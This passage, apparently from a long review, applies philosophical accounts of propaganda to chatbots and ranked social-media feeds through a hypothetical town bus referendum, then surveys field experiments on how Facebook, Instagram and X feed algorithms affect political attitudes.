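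A message can meet the first condition without containing a falsehood. Ross's example is an advertisement that Jesse Helms's campaign ran against Harvey Gantt in the 1990 Senate race in North Carolina. It showed white hands crumpling a job rejection letter while a voice blamed a racial quota. Gantt, who was Black, had publicly opposed such quotas. The advertisement never said that he supported them, but it led viewers to think he did.

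*The Defectiveness of Propaganda* defends this model and adds two conditions. First, the sender must have a direct political end. Otherwise, a school that taught Newton's physics on the government's behalf might count as spreading propaganda, because Newton's theory is not quite true. Second, the sender must know that the message is defective, or be at fault for not knowing. A politician who carefully repeats the best climate science of 2022 is not a propagandist, even if scientists overturn part of it in 2087. But a sincere Nazi who designs an antisemitic poster is one, because he is at fault for believing its message.

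This last condition covers cases that some theories of manipulation miss. On Noggle's 1996 account, an owner who honestly thinks the objections to the bus tax are trivial does not manipulate anybody. He can still be a propagandist on the present account if he should have realised that users would take their feeds for a fair sample of local opinion. The defect would lie in the selection. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* gives the similar example of a national news service that reports a battle with light losses but omits another with heavy losses. What it reports is true, but the audience assumes it has heard everything important.

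Ross accepts that people will disagree about which messages are defective. She thinks her conditions at least make the disagreement productive, because a critic has to explain how the message misleads. With a feed, the critic can do part of this by counting posts. If 60 per cent of local posts oppose the bus measure but only 10 per cent of the posts people see oppose it, the feed gives a false picture of opinion in the town, whether or not the measure is a good one.

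### Ideals that a message undermines

In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), the philosopher Jason Stanley looks for the fault in how propagandists use ideals. He focuses on what he calls undermining propaganda, which people present as embodying an ideal although it works against that ideal. If the owner in case 4 advertises his platform as a place where every neighbour gets an equal hearing, he appeals to the ideal of open debate while secretly undermining it. An operator who calls the chatbot in case 2 impartial does much the same.

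Stanley's explanation of why audiences are deceived by this fits these cases less well. He thinks people overlook the contradiction because they already hold a flawed ideology, such as a racist one that lets them praise freedom while denying it to their neighbours. The voter in case 4 can be deceived without a flawed ideology, because the owner has kept the relevant fact from her.

Stanley also thinks that propaganda can serve good causes. His example is the 1965 civil rights march at Selma, where Martin Luther King insisted on nonviolence while knowing that the marchers would meet extreme violence and that the press would show it. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* replies that nothing about this was misleading, and that it is rational to feel for people who are being beaten. This objection seems right, since calling Selma propaganda makes it harder to say what was wrong with the Helms advertisement.

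*Propaganda about Propaganda*, a more hostile critique, finds Stanley's definitions contradictory and doubts that propaganda does much harm, because voters would be ignorant and irrational even without it. That may be true of many voters, but it would still matter who was exploiting their ignorance and for what purpose.

### Propaganda and the power to act together

Hyska (2021), in *Propaganda, Irrationality, and Group Agency*, argues that all these accounts are wrong about what makes something propaganda. In one example, workers are trying to form a union, and managers hand out pamphlets about similar workplaces where the attempt led to outsourcing and the organisers lost their jobs. The stories are true, and anyone thinking of joining should take them into account. Hyska still considers the pamphlets propaganda, even though the workers who heed them are acting rationally.

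Some propaganda is not meant to be believed. Officials in Hafiz al-Assad's Syria praised him as the country's "premier pharmacist", and according to the political scientist Lisa Wedeen nobody believed it. Haifeng Huang, who studies similar messages in China, argues that they work as a display of strength. In his research, students who knew more of the government's messages were more likely to think it could keep order, and so less willing to dissent, but they were no more satisfied with it.

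Hyska concludes that propaganda characteristically creates or destroys group agency, the capacity of people to act together. Hyska offers this as a necessary condition, not a full definition, and allows that propaganda may be good. People who want to act together first have to find one another, and a feed can greatly affect whether they do. In case 4, residents who oppose the bus tax stop seeing each other's posts. Each may go on opposing it but assume that hardly anyone agrees, so nobody books a hall or prints a leaflet. A study that measured only changes in people's opinion of the tax would miss this effect.

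The account also suggests a different remedy. People who fear being misled can check facts on their own, but those who believe that resistance is hopeless need evidence that others are resisting, which Hyska points out they cannot supply by themselves.

### Applying the conditions to feeds and chatbots

| Condition | Chatbot with a secret instruction | Engagement-ranked feed | Owner-weighted feed |
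|---|---|---|---|
| Sender with a political aim | Yes, the operator | None at the platform | Yes, the owner |
| Mass audience | Yes, but everyone gets different words | Yes, but everyone gets different posts | Yes, but everyone gets different posts |
| Defective message or method | Advocacy passes for explanation | Users may mistake the slant for local opinion | Users may mistake the owner's slant for local opinion |
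| Effect on acting together | Probably small | Possible, but unplanned | Opponents may lose sight of one another |

On Ross's account, the owner in case 4 can make propaganda out of posts that other people wrote, even if he protests that he has not sent any message. In her discussion of art, she notes that Wagner did not compose his operas with Nazi ideology in mind, but the Nazis gave them new meanings and used them as propaganda. She therefore looks at how people use a work as well as why somebody made it. A resident may have posted about her grandmother's bus journey only because it was on her mind, but the owner can still use her post as propaganda.

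The engagement-ranked feed is harder to classify. Hyska's loose formula is that propaganda achieves its characteristic effect, or tends to, and that this is not a fluke. The slant towards buses in case 3 looks like a fluke, because the same ranking would have favoured opponents of the tax if they had written livelier posts. Herman and Chomsky had a stronger case against the newsrooms, because the pressures there worked in one direction for years. To make the same case against a feed, researchers would have to show that its ranking consistently helps one party or interest, and that the platform's business explains why.

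A feed can also carry someone else's propaganda. The campaign for the buses, for example, may be posting misleading claims that happen to draw a lot of replies. The campaign is then the propagandist, and the platform is a distributor that has made the campaign's work easier.

### When every reader gets a different message

Ross's definition of propaganda requires a group as the target, partly to exclude cases such as a parent telling a child to go to bed. A chatbot that talks to one voter at a time can still meet this requirement, because its operator has given one instruction that applies to thousands of conversations. Similarly, a party that sends out a thousand canvassers with the same script is addressing the public, even though each canvasser talks to one person at a time.

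The chatbot may also give different people different arguments. It might tell a commuter that the buses will reduce traffic and a pensioner that they will stop at the hospital. It makes more sense to identify propaganda by the common purpose and method behind such messages than to require that everyone receive the same one. Otherwise, a campaign could avoid the label by rewording its leaflets for each household.

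Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025), in *Slopaganda*, treat this variety as the main novelty. They combine "propaganda" with "slop", slang for unwanted AI-generated content, and define slopaganda as slop that people spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. A newspaper looks the same to every reader, but generative AI lets a propagandist write for narrow groups or individuals, faster and more cheaply than a team of writers could. They think that slopaganda already includes many AI-written "local" news stories, which readers are likely to trust more than the national press. Their only example is the 3,000 such stories a week that News Corp Australia was producing, according to *The Guardian*.

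Klincewicz and colleagues' definition of slopaganda excludes some famous cases. During the 2024 American election, Donald Trump posted AI-generated images suggesting that Taylor Swift had endorsed him. They do not count this as slopaganda because it was a single act that relied on Trump's huge audience. The chatbot in case 2 is also hard to classify under their definition. It produces targeted political content in quantity, but the voter asked for an explanation and wanted, or thought she wanted, the answer she got.

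It is unclear how much tailoring adds to a message's persuasive effect. Klincewicz and colleagues cite emerging evidence that tailoring works, but it added little in the experiments Simon reviews. Klincewicz and colleagues also think the panic over Cambridge Analytica was unjustified. Their argument about repetition has stronger evidence, since many experiments have found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true after encountering it several times. A propagandist who can produce endless variations of a claim can repeat it without seeming to. But they acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how repetition works alongside everything else that persuades people.

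Personalisation may weaken some propaganda. The Chinese evening news displays the state's power partly because viewers know that everyone else is watching too. People can't tell from a private chat what their neighbours have heard, so it is a poor way to make a crowd feel strong or scare one into dispersing.

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), based on fieldwork in Taiwan and India, suggests that deception is a smaller part of propaganda than one might expect. It found that Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. In Taiwan, people who work against propaganda saw deception as one part of a wider effort to distort how common certain narratives appear online. A definition that requires a defect in each message would miss much of what worries them, because many honest-looking posts, each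 of them defensible, can together make a fringe opinion look like the general view.

### What is lost when nobody can compare

In 2018 a reporter at the website Deadspin noticed that newsreaders at local television stations across the United States were delivering a warning about biased news. He put the clips side by side and found that the words were identical. Klincewicz and colleagues recount that Sinclair, which owned all the stations, had sent them a script that the newsreaders could not change without risking their careers. Viewers of any one station could not have known this, but the reporter could find out because every broadcast was public.

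Nobody outside the company could do the same with the conversations in case 2, because the operator holds the records. Researchers can pose as users and compare the answers, and clumsy tampering does come to light, as in 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up South African politics in answers to unrelated questions. A careful operator would be harder to catch, because he could limit the instruction to one town, or to people who sound undecided, and testers who did not fit the description would see nothing odd. Jongepier and Klenk observe that Othello at least has Emilia, who eventually exposes Iago, while people online have few people to expose whoever is manipulating them.

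Opponents of the measure cannot answer arguments they never see. The chatbot could also tell drivers that the new routes will keep every parking space, and tell cyclists that the same routes will replace half of them. If a campaign did this in leaflets, someone would eventually compare them in public. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, suggest that people would often resist a message if they knew that others were getting a conflicting one. Voters also lose a way of understanding each other. Two neighbours who have heard different facts may each decide that the other is unreasonable, even though they would agree on a lot if they discussed what they had heard.

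Door-to-door canvassers adapt what they say to their listeners, as chatbots do, and nobody records those conversations either. But a campaign needs many canvassers, and some will refuse to mislead people or will tell a journalist, whereas one person can change what a chatbot says by editing its system prompt.

### Benn and Lazar on power

Secrecy makes the power of platforms harder to check, but Benn and Lazar think this power would be a problem even without secrecy. They examine what they call Automated Influence, the use of AI to gather and analyse data about people and to target them with messages or content intended to shape their behaviour. They argue that the usual objections to it are fairly weak as complaints by individuals and much stronger as complaints about how society is arranged.

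An interactional objection, in Benn and Lazar's terms, is an individual complaint based on what one person owes another, such as not lying to her. A structural objection concerns the combined effect of all the interactions, especially on who has power and knowledge. Nobody has a personal right to a particular distribution of power, so people have to decide together which one they want.

Benn and Lazar's first example is privacy. Suppose a company works out a user's sexuality from the podcasts she plays and the pages she visits. They doubt that the inference itself wrongs her, because she and the service produced the data together and there is nothing wrong with drawing a sound conclusion from facts one properly knows. She also cannot protect herself by refusing consent. A model may need data from only about a fifth of the population, and once that many people have agreed, it can make predictions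 about her from the little she cannot avoid revealing. Her only real alternative is to stay off the internet, which is hardly a free choice.

Prediction is profitable, so companies always have a reason to record more of people's lives, and people fill their homes with the devices that do it. In the structural version of the objection, Benn and Lazar argue that society is less free and less equal because a few people could misuse these records, even if nobody does.

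They treat exploitation in a similar way. One person's data is almost worthless, so someone who swaps it for a free service has not obviously been cheated. They compare the company to a collector who buys the pieces of a valuable jigsaw from millions of owners and then has to pay to assemble it. Users collectively have a better complaint, because they have jointly made something enormously valuable, and the companies alone control it and decide what anyone may learn from it. During the Covid pandemic, executives at Apple and Google decided how to balance privacy against public health when using phone data, and elected governments had to accept their terms.

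Benn and Lazar reject the idea that manipulation has to be hidden, but they are skeptical of claims that technology controls people. They think that targeted advertising seldom changes anyone's mind, and that a message designed to exploit someone's biases is not very different from other advertising. They worry instead about "stochastic manipulation", which has only a small chance of swaying each person but can reliably shift a population.

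Suppose that 10,000 people vote in the bus referendum, and that without interference the measure would lose by 5,050 votes to 4,950. The owner's boost gives each opponent a 2 per cent chance of changing sides. About 101 switch, and the measure passes by 5,051 to 4,949. The owner needed only 51 people to switch, so he was almost certain to win if they made up their minds independently, even though each opponent was 98 per cent likely to be unaffected. If the measure had been losing by 6,000 to 4,000, the same boost would not have changed the result. Experiments are needed to establish whether boosts really have effects of this size.

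Benn and Lazar think that stochastic manipulation does not seriously wrong the individuals whose minds it changes. Someone who tries to manipulate a hundred people, with a small chance of success each time, treats them all with the same disrespect. If the one person he sways had a very serious complaint, the other ninety-nine would have complaints almost as serious, which seems implausible. But the owner in the example can be confident that about a hundred opponents will switch, though he can't tell which ones. Even if no single voter has much of a complaint, the town as a whole has a serious one, because he has decided its referendum.

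Manipulation can do harm even when it fails. People tend to think that others are easier to influence than themselves. Benn and Lazar ask readers to imagine that some of their fellow citizens might be Cylons, the robots in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* that pass for humans and can be reprogrammed at any time. Few people would bother to argue with a neighbour who might be one. The platforms could disclose how well their influence works, which might calm or confirm such fears, but they keep most of the evidence to themselves.

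Benn and Lazar also blame recommendation systems for leading people to human manipulators, whose material holds attention. Klincewicz and colleagues describe a study that partly supports this, in which Mark Alfano and others programmed a bot to search YouTube, click on the top five recommendations and repeat the process. For some search terms, such as the names of certain right-wing commentators, about half of the most recommended videos promoted conspiracy theories. For others, such as tiny homes, very few did. Because the bot clicked on whatever came up, the study shows where the recommendations led in about 2020, but not how many people followed them.

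Benn and Lazar call the result a crisis of legitimacy. A company that governs what people see can point only to its users' consent, which does little to justify its power, for the reasons Benn and Lazar gave about privacy. But most remedies also require somebody to exercise power. A platform that promoted whatever it thought was good for people to know would have even more control over them. Giving that control to a government would be worse, since governments already have so much power over their citizens. Benn and Lazar call this an impasse and leave it to others to find new forms of collective self-government.

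The impasse may be less complete than they think, because people can remove a power without giving it to someone else. To enforce a rule against owners secretly boosting one side of a referendum, inspectors would need to see the scoring formula, but they would not get to write it. The rule would not help with case 3, where nobody is boosting anything but somebody still has to choose a formula, and it is not obvious who should.

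### Political equality

In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, Christiano connects this kind of power to the idea that citizens should have an equal say. Besides feed filtering, he discusses microtargeting, which sends different political messages to small groups, and hypernudging, which keeps adjusting how choices appear to a person based on what she did last. He argues that these techniques can polarize an electorate and so make it worse at deliberating. He also argues that algorithms can spread fake news, which wastes the knowledge that broad participation should bring to a democracy.

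His point about equality does not depend on anyone believing anything false. Some people have the means to use these techniques and know enough to resist them, while others are vulnerable to them. Everyone in the bus referendum has one vote, but the owner also has some influence over thousands of other people's votes. A well-informed voter with time to read the council's budget is better protected from him than a tired one who gets all her news from her feed. Many older inequalities, including those in advertising money and education, have the same effect, so the complaint applies to much more than algorithms.

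### Did newspapers have the same power?

Newspaper owners slanted the news to suit their politics long before anybody ranked posts, and many towns had only one paper. Goebbels had cheap radios made to carry Nazi broadcasts into people's homes. Hyska notes in *Of Martyrs and Robots* that since 2016 liberals in the United States have accused the broadcasters Fox and Sinclair, as well as Russia, of propaganda. If the owner in case 4 is only doing what newspaper owners did, it seems odd to speak of a new crisis.

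A platform owner's power is weaker than a press baron's in one respect, because the voter can find the case against the bus tax in a few seconds, whereas someone in a town with one newspaper might never have come across it. But a press baron had to print his slant where his rivals could read it and complain. He also had little idea which articles had changed anyone's mind, while a platform can track how each user responds and adjust what it shows her next. Newspapers also did not carry most of what neighbours said to each other. A platform that lowers the ranking of the shopkeeper's posts is interfering in a conversation between residents, which is closer to tampering with their mail than to writing a slanted editorial.

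How much these differences matter depends partly on how much feeds and chatbots change people's opinions. Either way, the comparison is a weak defence, because plenty of people thought the press barons had too much power too. But to be consistent, anyone who objects to the secret boost in case 4 should also object to Sinclair's script.

### Verdict on the five cases

Case 1 is not propaganda, because nobody at the company has a political aim and the voter chose which side to hear. Benn and Lazar would still ask who controls the chatbot. The operator could turn case 1 into case 2 at any time, and the voter would have no say.

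Case 2 is propaganda on Ross's account if the operator is serving a political cause and the instruction applies to many users. If he has singled out this one voter, it is not propaganda, though he may still be manipulating her. The result is less clear on Hyska's account, since a chatbot can change how thousands of people vote without affecting their capacity to act together. In terms of power, the case is bad because the operator can influence an election and outsiders will struggle to find out.

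The platform in case 3 is not a propagandist under Ross's conditions because it has no political aim. It would come closer to being one in Herman and Chomsky's sense if its ranking kept helping the same side. Benn and Lazar's objection applies fully, because it does not require anyone to intend the slant. A private formula is shaping a public decision, and the townspeople have never had a chance to approve or change the formula.

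Case 4 is the clearest example on both views. The owner has a political aim and a mass audience, and he gives people a false impression of what their neighbours think. He also makes it harder for his opponents to organise. Even if the measure would have passed anyway, he has used a power over the vote that nobody gave him.

The threat in case 5 is coercion, and the posts are propaganda if enough users write them to make the measure look more popular than it is. Wedeen describes a Syrian officer who ordered his soldiers to recount their dreams from the night before, and one soldier after another reported a vision of the president's greatness. They did not have to believe what they said. Like the soldiers, users who post under threat learn that someone can make them say things, which may discourage them from opposing the platform next time.

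## Do ranked feeds change political beliefs?

In case 4, the owner won the bus referendum because the example assumed that each opponent had a 2 per cent chance of changing sides. Since 2020, researchers have measured the effects of real feeds by altering them for tens of thousands of users and then asking those users about politics. In the first large experiments, on Facebook and Instagram, changing the feed hardly changed users' opinions. In a later experiment on X, switching the algorithm on shifted opinions by several percentage points, but switching it off had no effect.

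### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 American presidential election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on live Facebook and Instagram feeds. The academics took no pay from Meta, had the final say over the papers and registered their analysis plans in advance. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the project's independent evaluator, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

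In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the ranked one. Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works, reports a sample of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil posts by almost half but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. People who were given it also spent much less time on both platforms.

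After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in their opinions on issues, their political knowledge or their affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers usually measure this warmth by asking for a rating between 0 and 100 degrees. In a companion experiment, Guess and others removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Iyer reports that these users saw less political news and, in one analysis, knew less about current events, but were no more or less polarized.

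Many people blame polarization on echo chambers, where users hear mostly from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that the typical American user got about half of what they saw on Facebook from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and about 15 per cent from the other side. They then ran a three-month experiment with 23,377 users, in which they ranked all content from like-minded sources lower in the treatment group's feeds. Like-minded posts made up 36 per cent of what this group saw, compared with 54 per cent in the control group, or 92 posts on a typical day instead of 143. Most of the posts that replaced them came from sources with no clear leaning.

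Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarization, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. For seven of the eight, the estimate was within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, which is equivalent to 1.5 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. The estimate for the eighth, which covered vote choice and opinions of the candidates, was less certain. One possible reason is that explicitly political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what the typical user saw. People also hear about politics from television and from each other, so even a large change to a feed may only slightly change what they hear overall.

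Removing political advertisements made no detectable difference either. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested this for six weeks before the election, in experiments with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*). But parties had aimed most of their presidential advertisements at people who already supported them, so there were few people to persuade.

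David Lazer, who worked on the first four papers, said the algorithms were "making it easier for people to do what they're inclined to do" (Fortune, 2023). If Lazer is right, feeds mostly reflect people's existing politics.

### Sixty-three emergency measures

For much of this period, however, Facebook was not running its usual algorithm, because Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the share of news views on Facebook that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent after election day.

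This matters because Guess and colleagues had reported 41 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which readers could take as evidence that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24 per cent drop and had been in force throughout, the usual algorithm would have shown only about 22 per cent less. This estimate is rough at best, because the dates do not match exactly and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

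Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that replacing the algorithm with something other than a chronological feed might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues instead object that Meta altered the ordinary feed, the one used for comparison, during the experiment. Their objection is fair, though it is less damaging to the findings on attitudes. They showed that the experiment was a poor test of whether Facebook's usual algorithm changes people's opinions, but did not show that it does.

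Outsiders cannot easily work out what difference the measures made. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* reports that a leaked congressional memo describes only 12 of the 63. Some of those 12 reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that it contained hate speech or incitement. A 70 per cent probability, for example, led to a 70 per cent cut in distribution.

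The measures also make the newest paper from the project harder to interpret. In an experiment with nearly 16,000 participants, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, reduced how much users saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Exposure fell by about 70 per cent, but beliefs and attitudes did not measurably change, even among people who had been seeing a lot of such material. However, Meta had already cleaned up the control group's feeds, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The change was also small, since a Facebook user in the treatment group lost only about three of the 250 posts they would otherwise have seen each day.

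We would learn little about the bus referendum from even a perfect version of this experiment, because a feed can lean heavily towards the buses without containing any false posts.

### Switching X's algorithm on

The Meta experiments all took something away from existing users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of switching people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. The researchers could do this without X's help because X let users choose between the two feeds in 2023.

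The polling company YouGov recruited active American users in July 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so some people switched the algorithm off for the study and others switched it on.

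The table shows the results for both groups, in per cent.

| | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithmic feed | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
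| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Zelensky. These estimates are uncertain because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed. The 95 per cent interval for the Trump question, for example, runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points.

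When a survey includes enough questions, a few will show striking results by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Switching the algorithm off changed none of the answers in the table by more than about a point. That half of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. The second and third columns show that, after seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along.

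Neither party loyalty nor affective polarization changed measurably. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions about current issues change faster than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to shift. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats, though the sample was too small to be sure. This looks more like people hardening or extending views they were already open to than converting to new ones.

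### The accounts people keep following

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent and the share of liberal posts from 32 to 33 per cent. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, probably because far more Democrats than Republicans took part.

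The algorithm changed whose posts people saw more than it changed how many conservative posts they saw. Posts from news organisations fell from 27 to 11 per cent of the feed, while posts from political activists rose from 22 to 27 per cent. The posts it picked also averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed.

People who switched the algorithm on began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. They became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. Posts from the accounts they followed would still appear in their chronological feed if they later switched the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues checked this in a smaller group of participants. Those who had spent the experiment on the algorithm had about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds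 than those who had never switched it on.

This may explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. By then, people had followed the accounts it had promoted and kept reading them. This also complicates Lazer's description of what algorithms do. A feed may make it easier for people to read what they are inclined to read, but some of those inclinations may have come from the feed.

Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. Participants had chosen their own feeds before the experiment, and the quarter who had picked the chronological one were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences like these and got similar results. But they could not adjust for traits the survey had not measured, such as how much someone likes to control what they read, which might affect both the choice of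 feed and the reaction to an algorithm. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because it makes the people who switched feeds comparable only with those in the same group who did not.

### Following new people on purpose

If the lasting effect on X comes from the accounts people followed, getting people to follow new accounts should change their politics without any change to the algorithm. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this during the 2024 election campaign. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December.

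Some participants were recommended creators who mostly talk about politics. Others were recommended creators who mostly post about everyday interests but occasionally explain an issue such as climate change. A placebo group got creators who almost never mention politics. Recommendations alone led to only modest viewing, so the researchers also offered some people $20 a time for correctly answering questions about the creators in fortnightly quizzes. The results below are for people who were offered the quizzes.

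Around election time, both groups with progressive creators were about 0.1 SD more liberal on policy than the placebo group, partly because the placebo group had moved to the right. Chmel and colleagues think that shift happened because the quizzes led people to spend about 10 per cent more time on social media when conservative material was doing especially well there. This would fit the result on X, but it is an explanation after the fact.

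The effect on donations is harder to explain away. Following progressive creators shifted donations toward liberal over conservative causes by about 10 percentage points, compared with both the placebo group and people who received no recommendations. People assigned to the mostly political creators also became several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. Participants did not become measurably more likely to vote or attend a protest.

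Creators who seldom discussed politics changed policy opinions about as much as those who discussed it constantly, so each of their political videos probably had a much larger effect. Participants found these creators more informative and trustworthy. A ranking formula that counts political posts would not capture this influence, because a cook with a loyal audience may change opinions about a bus tax with only a few videos.

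The quizzes make it hard to know how much of this would happen in ordinary life. People studying for a $20 quiz question probably pay closer attention than someone scrolling on a bus. But people who find a creator for themselves may trust that creator more than people who are paid to watch, so the effect in ordinary life could be smaller or larger than the one measured.

### Removing an algorithm and introducing one

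Suppose a woman moves to a new town, where a neighbour introduces her to his friends. They share his politics, and over the next year she adopts many of their views. When he moves away, she keeps the friends and her new opinions. Anyone who compared her opinions just before and just after he left would wrongly conclude that he had never influenced her.

Experiments that remove an algorithm have the same limitation. They test what would happen over the next few weeks or months if a platform gave its existing users a different feed. A regulator who wants to require a chronological option needs to know this, and the results so far indicate that it would do little to change anyone's politics. Experiments that introduce an algorithm measure its effect on people who have not been using it, so finding no effect from removing an algorithm cannot show that it had no influence in the past.

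In 2023, Nyhan and colleagues acknowledged two limits of their Facebook experiment. It could not capture the effects of earlier Facebook use, and it decreased like-minded content, for ethical reasons, when increasing it might have had a larger effect on polarization. However, they found no sign that the results depended on how long someone had been on Facebook. If years of use had already shaped people's beliefs, one might expect newer users to react differently.

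It is also unclear how far the finding from X applies to Facebook. X is a more political platform, and Gauthier and colleagues studied it three years later, under an owner with strong political views. To test whether the explanation based on followed accounts also applies to Facebook, researchers would need to switch on its algorithm for people who had not been using it.

In deactivation experiments, people leave the platform entirely, so they also stop seeing posts there from the accounts they follow. If those accounts are the source of the influence, leaving should have more effect than switching to a chronological feed. Some evidence supports this. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who left Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarized. In the larger experiment before the 2020 election, which involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, researchers paid about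 a quarter of participants to stay away for six weeks and the rest for one. Those who left for longer reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

None of these designs shows what politics would be like if platforms had never ranked posts. People with chronological feeds still read posts by friends who get their news from ranked feeds, and politicians and journalists still write posts they hope will rank highly. If ranking has made public debate angrier in this way, it has done so for the control group too.

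An experiment that assigned people to different feeds on the day they joined would at least avoid the problem of past use. Platforms could easily run one but seldom let outsiders do so. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, recommend using open networks such as Bluesky, where independent researchers can build and test their own ranking systems. But people who choose Bluesky may not be much like people who use Facebook.

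### Moving hostile posts up or down

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, and those changes can have opposing effects. Facebook's chronological feed contained less incivility than its ranked feed, but more politics and more misinformation. Some researchers have therefore kept the platform's own feed and changed only where certain kinds of post appear in it.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to rearrange people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds altered for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed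 it.

When the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did. In a parallel experiment, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, and people felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues say each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. Both intervals come close to zero, but the two effects are in opposite directions, as we would expect if hostile posts are responsible.

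Everyone had agreed to install the extension, but 74 per cent said afterwards that they had not noticed it affecting their experience on X. Others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. A ranking can evidently nudge people's feelings towards millions of fellow citizens without their being able to say what happened.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects hold up over a longer period. It compared five alternative rankings among 9,386 Facebook, X and Reddit users from September 2024 to February 2025. One promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and pushed down insults and outrage. Another added stories from reliable news organisations with varied politics. The other three were also meant to bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, for example by showing posts that both would probably find valuable.

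Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt warmer towards the other party and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The two rankings described above had the largest effects, at a little over 0.04 SD each. These effects are very small, but the extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

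With these rankings, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a platform cannot assume that a less divisive feed would be bad for business. But users reported somewhat worse experiences, mainly with the rankings that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

### What people think matters, and what they think others believe

A feed can also affect politics by changing which issues seem important. The first result from X is an example. Someone who starts to rank crime and immigration above other problems may vote for a different candidate, even if she hasn't changed her mind about what to do about either. In the bus referendum, a feed full of stories about traffic jams might help the measure even if no story mentioned the tax.

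There is less evidence that feeds change what people believe about their opponents. Removing reshared posts from Facebook did not measurably change how polarized users thought the country was. The five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested did not change how much people thought partisans supported political violence, though they made people slightly more trusting of others in general. The evidence on false beliefs about facts is mixed. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* cites a study of American adults in 2016 that found no clear link between using Facebook and holding political misperceptions, and describes later experimental results as inconsistent.

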